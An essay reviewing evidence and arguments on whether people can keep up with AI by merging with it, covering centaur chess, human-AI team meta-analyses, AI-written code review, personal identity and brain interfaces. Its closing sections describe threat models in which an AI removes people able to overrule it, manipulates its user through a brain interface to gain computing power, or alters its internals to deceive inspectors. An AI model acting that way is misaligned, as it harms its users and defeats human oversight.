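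According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), engines had by then been so strong for years that having a person choose between them was pointless. The choice became worthwhile again when strong engines that worked on different principles appeared, but by then a program was making it. The review's conclusion that the value people add can shift from judging moves to managing engines describes the earlier change well, but a program turned out to be able to learn to manage engines too.

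Shoresh tested how much a weaker partner could still contribute by building a chess team entirely out of programs. Maia had learned to imitate human players, Leela had learned by playing against itself, and a third component chose which of them moved in each position. Shoresh found that teamwork had a high potential to beat either program alone, and that a network trained to recognise their relative strengths chose better than a chess expert did. The weaker, human-like player could therefore still be useful, but the team didn't need a person, because both that player and the component that chose when to use it were programs.

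Chess also suggests that Shulman's "few weeks or months" may be too short, because people remained useful partners to chess programs for years after the programs overtook them. But chess engines improved more slowly in those years than AI does now, and people would presumably stop being useful sooner if their partner improved faster.

### Experiments with people and AI

To test whether people and AI work better together, researchers have to compare the team with both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, teams did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments were published between January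 2020 and June 2023, so most of the systems were older than today's language models.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise in *AutoAnalysis* with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. They used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by how much individual scores vary. If that variation is 10 points on a test, a g of 0.5 means the averages differ by 5 points.

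| Comparison | Earlier systems (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI clearly helped people, but human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. Only 171 of the results in the 2026 analysis included a test of the AI alone, so the lower row rests on far fewer experiments than the upper one. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between experiments.

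A person and an AI working together can be more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose the AI gets 90 percent of cases right and the person gets 70 percent. If she overrules it in a fifth of the cases, picked more or less at random, the team gets 86 percent right (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70).

She could still improve the result if she knew when to step in. Suppose the AI is right only half the time in a particular tenth of the cases, where she is right 80 percent of the time. If she takes over only those cases, the team gets 93 percent right. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams which divided up the work tended to do better, although their analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

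*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reply to the earlier analysis, argues that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. It reanalyses all 74 studies behind the earlier results. When the AI explained its advice, teams tended to beat the better partner if people also found out whether the answers were right, and tended to do worse if they didn't. The evidence is tentative because few researchers have varied these conditions in a single experiment.

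A person with an implant would face the same problem. The implant could deliver the AI's advice faster, but she would still have to learn from experience when to overrule it. As AI improves, her own judgement should be better in fewer cases, and those cases may be harder to recognise.

### Code review at a software company

Teams in experiments include a person because the researchers put one there, but a company can remove people who slow it down, or ask less of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happened at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another engineer normally reviews before the company adopts it.

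The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end AI wrote about 90 percent of them. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
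|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled. The number that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 percent of the total to 32 percent. Humans approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, both before and after.

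He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug after an AI-written change than to add a feature. These measures would miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its use, and its developers chose when to start using it.

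The human share is fixed in the bottleneck formula, but this company reduced it when people couldn't keep up. Implants might have let the reviewers respond faster, but if they spent most of their time understanding the code, the company would still have had a reason to leave them out. Vaccaro and colleagues' results also suggest a reason to leave people out, since the team may do better without a person who overrules the AI at the wrong times.

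### Whether the merged person survives

If people avoid this by moving more and more of their thinking into a computer, it becomes doubtful whether they are the ones keeping up. Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, interviewed the philosopher Susan Schneider, who imagines a shop in 2040 that sells brain enhancements. One package, called "Merge", transfers all of a customer's mental functions to remote computers over five years. Schneider advises customers to think hard about what they are before they buy it. Her argument is roughly this:

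1. A person survives only if whatever makes her that person survives.
2. This may depend on a working biological brain.
3. Merging replaces more and more of the brain's work with chips.
4. At some point, therefore, merging may end the person's life, even if something that behaves like her carries on.

She also worries about consciousness, the fact that it feels like something to be a person. Nobody knows whether a chip can support it. If chips can't, replacing the relevant parts of the brain with them would leave what philosophers call a zombie, which acts normally but has no experiences. This could happen even if the customer's memories and personality appeared unchanged.

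Schneider, in *Mind design*, suggests that people who favour radical enhancement often think of the mind as a program that could run on a brain or a computer. She considers this view deeply flawed. One difficulty is that a program can be copied. If a company could run a woman's program on one computer, it could also run it on two, and the two copies would then live different lives. They can't both be her if they are different people, and there is no obvious reason why only one would be her.

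In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) describes someone who keeps adding chips to her brain and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" Schneider leaves open what a person is, so her argument doesn't show that merging is fatal. A single chip that moves a cursor seems unlikely to make her someone else, since it doesn't replace any part of the brain she thinks with. The concern is much more serious for a mind that runs almost entirely on silicon, as McConaghy expects.

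The philosopher David Chalmers has defended gradual replacement. In a 1995 paper he imagined surgeons replacing a man's nerve cells one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. The man would talk and behave as before, because each chip would send the same signals as the cell it replaced. If his experiences faded along the way, he would describe a bright red that he barely saw, even though his thinking was unimpaired. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded the experiences would probably remain.

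In 2010 he extended the idea to survival. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of someone's brain each month for 100 months. If the person survives each replacement, the person survives the whole process. The reasoning is valid, but a critic can deny that the person certainly survives each step. Another philosopher, Derek Parfit, argued that survival need not be all-or-nothing, and that what matters is how closely a later person's memories, intentions and character connect with the earlier person's. On his view, merging might preserve anywhere from a little to most of what matters.

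Schneider is interested in such replacements as a test of whether chips can support consciousness. If surgeons put chips into the parts of the brain responsible for it and the patients noticed no loss, she thinks people would have reason to believe that the chips can support it. But patients whose chips did exactly the same job as the tissue they replaced would report no loss even if they had lost some consciousness, so the test, like Chalmers' argument, depends on the judgement that people could not be so wrong about their own experience.

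A larger problem for the case for merging is that Chalmers' chips do only what the old cells did. A brain made of them might run faster but would otherwise think as before. Merging is supposed to add abilities, and each addition changes what the person thinks and perhaps what she wants. Someone who accepts that exact replacement preserves a person can still doubt that a person would survive becoming a thousand times more intelligent. People survive the large changes of growing up, but growing up doesn't involve another system taking over most of their thinking.

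### Whether a computer can be part of a mind

Andy Clark and Chalmers offered another way to see the computer's contribution as the person's own. *The Extended Mind* (1998) describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up its address. Inga, another visitor, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook plays the same part in Otto's life as memory does in Inga's, so its contents are part of his mind even though they are outside his skull.

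Clark and Chalmers didn't want to count everything a person might look up as part of her mind, so they noted four conditions that Otto's notebook meets. He always carries it, gets information from it easily, trusts it without checking, and wrote down only what he had already accepted. An implanted computer could meet the first three conditions better than any notebook. If those three are enough, a person could add a great deal to her mind without replacing any of her brain, and Schneider's worry about losing the brain wouldn't arise.

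It is less clear that an AI system would count as part of a person's mind, because it produces conclusions she has never considered, whereas Otto's notebook contains only what he put there. If she trusts those conclusions automatically, they may work like her own beliefs, but she has no more reason to think them true than if a stranger had told her. If she checks each one, her own speed limits the team again. An AI system could also have aims of its own, which the notebook does not, and it might then be better described as a second mind in the same head.

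### Who makes the decisions

A person could survive merging with a machine and still lose control of what she does. A manager who signs reports she hasn't read has lost control, though nothing threatens her identity.

Ashby's measure of selection shows that the person who makes the final choice may do little of the selecting. Suppose a computer considers a million plans, shows a merged person the best two, and lets her choose. Selecting one plan from a million takes about 20 bits, and she has supplied one of them. That can be enough if the computer narrowed the plans down as she would have wished, just as the employer in Ashby's example was happy for his secretary to look up the plumber. But if the computer left out every plan she would have preferred, her free choice between the last two makes little difference.

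Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models how much a person with an implant could genuinely consent to. The model assumes that the person's own brain must do the thinking that makes her consent valid. She can use an external machine for the rest, but her brain has to handle whatever passes between them:

capacity for consent = g(brain's capacity, information exchanged), where information exchanged ≤ brain's capacity

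The function g rises with both quantities, so the brain sets a limit that a better machine can't raise. In the model, AI's ability grows exponentially, and eventually a person with only an implant can't match it while still giving real consent.

Kitamura proposes adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The model counts them as part of the person's brain and lets them grow without limit, so the ceiling disappears. It also assumes that large organoids threaten a person's identity and that computers don't, which Schneider would dispute. The results therefore follow mostly from what the model counts as the person. Someone who accepts Clark and Chalmers' view could count the computer too, which would remove the ceiling without organoids.

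A brain implant has already affected one patient's ability to make decisions. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported on a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes deep in his brain. With the current on, he could look after himself but was manic and not competent to make decisions, while with it off he was competent but bedridden. His doctors asked him which he preferred while the current was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

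The patient's doctors could find out what he wanted by switching the device off. Someone who did most of her thinking in a computer might have no unassisted state to return to. The people around her might have to rely on the combined system's output to judge whether a decision was really hers.

### Interfaces as an aid to alignment

Merging might still be worthwhile if it helped make AI safe, even if merged people couldn't keep up. niplav considers several ways an interface could do this:

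- The AI could describe possible outcomes, and the person's brain signals could show how much she wanted each one.
- She could follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and stop it when it went wrong.
- She could do the part of the work most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leave the rest to the AI.
- She could overrule the AI's actions directly.

People can already do most of these things with a screen and a keyboard. A person can rate an outcome with one click, for instance. If she misunderstands what the outcome would be like, a direct reading of her brain will be mistaken too. niplav also doubts that the brain contains a clear list of final values, separate from what people want only as a means to something else. Before a person could follow an AI's reasoning, researchers would have to translate it into terms she can understand, as circuit tracing does for some prompts.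 A human planner would slow the system down, and an AI with different aims would have a reason to remove anyone who could overrule it.

An interface could therefore make supervision somewhat faster, but researchers would still need a supervision method that works. It could also speed up the people who build more powerful AI, unless safety researchers got it first. After reviewing the arguments, niplav valued research on these interfaces about one and a half times as highly as before, but still preferred other approaches such as interpretability.

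Shulman sees a dilemma in using brain interfaces to align AI. An advanced AI that is trying to help will understand what people mean when they speak, so it has little need to read their brains, and people shouldn't give an AI they don't trust access to their brains. He does see a possible use in checking what people intend. If American and Chinese leaders could verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty, they might be more willing to sign one, which would help slow AI down. But nobody has a device that can detect sincerity, and each side would have to trust whoever built it.

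### Giving a machine access to the brain

A merged person would be in much closer contact with the machine she was supposed to control. niplav warns that an AI able to write signals into the brain could take control of its user and use her to get more computing power. People have long experience of verbal manipulation and some ability to resist it, but nothing comparable has prepared the brain for an opponent that acts directly on its cells. Limiting the AI to a few signals in one small region of the brain would reduce the danger but also make the connection less useful.

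No AI system has done this to anyone, and today's implants are far too crude for detailed control. But the Dutch patient's case shows that even a simple current in the wrong place can unintentionally alter a person's mood and judgement. The trust that would make a computer part of someone's mind also adds to the risk. Otto trusts his notebook without question, so anyone who secretly changed an entry could send him to the wrong address.

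Reading brain signals also carries risks. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues recorded volunteers' brain activity with a cheap headset while showing them images such as bank cards and numbers. The signals made private facts, such as a volunteer's bank or the first digit of a PIN, easier to guess, reducing the uncertainty by about 15 to 40 percent. Implants might reveal more or less than the headset, depending on where the electrodes were. Schneider told Horgan that without legal safeguards, companies could sell people's thoughts to the highest bidder and dictators would have the ultimate device for mind control.

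If an interface only reads from the brain, an AI can't use it to change the brain directly, though it could learn how its user thinks and choose its words accordingly. niplav points out that an AI might also alter its own internal workings to manipulate someone inspecting them. A read-only interface would also not be enough for merging, which requires signals in both directions.
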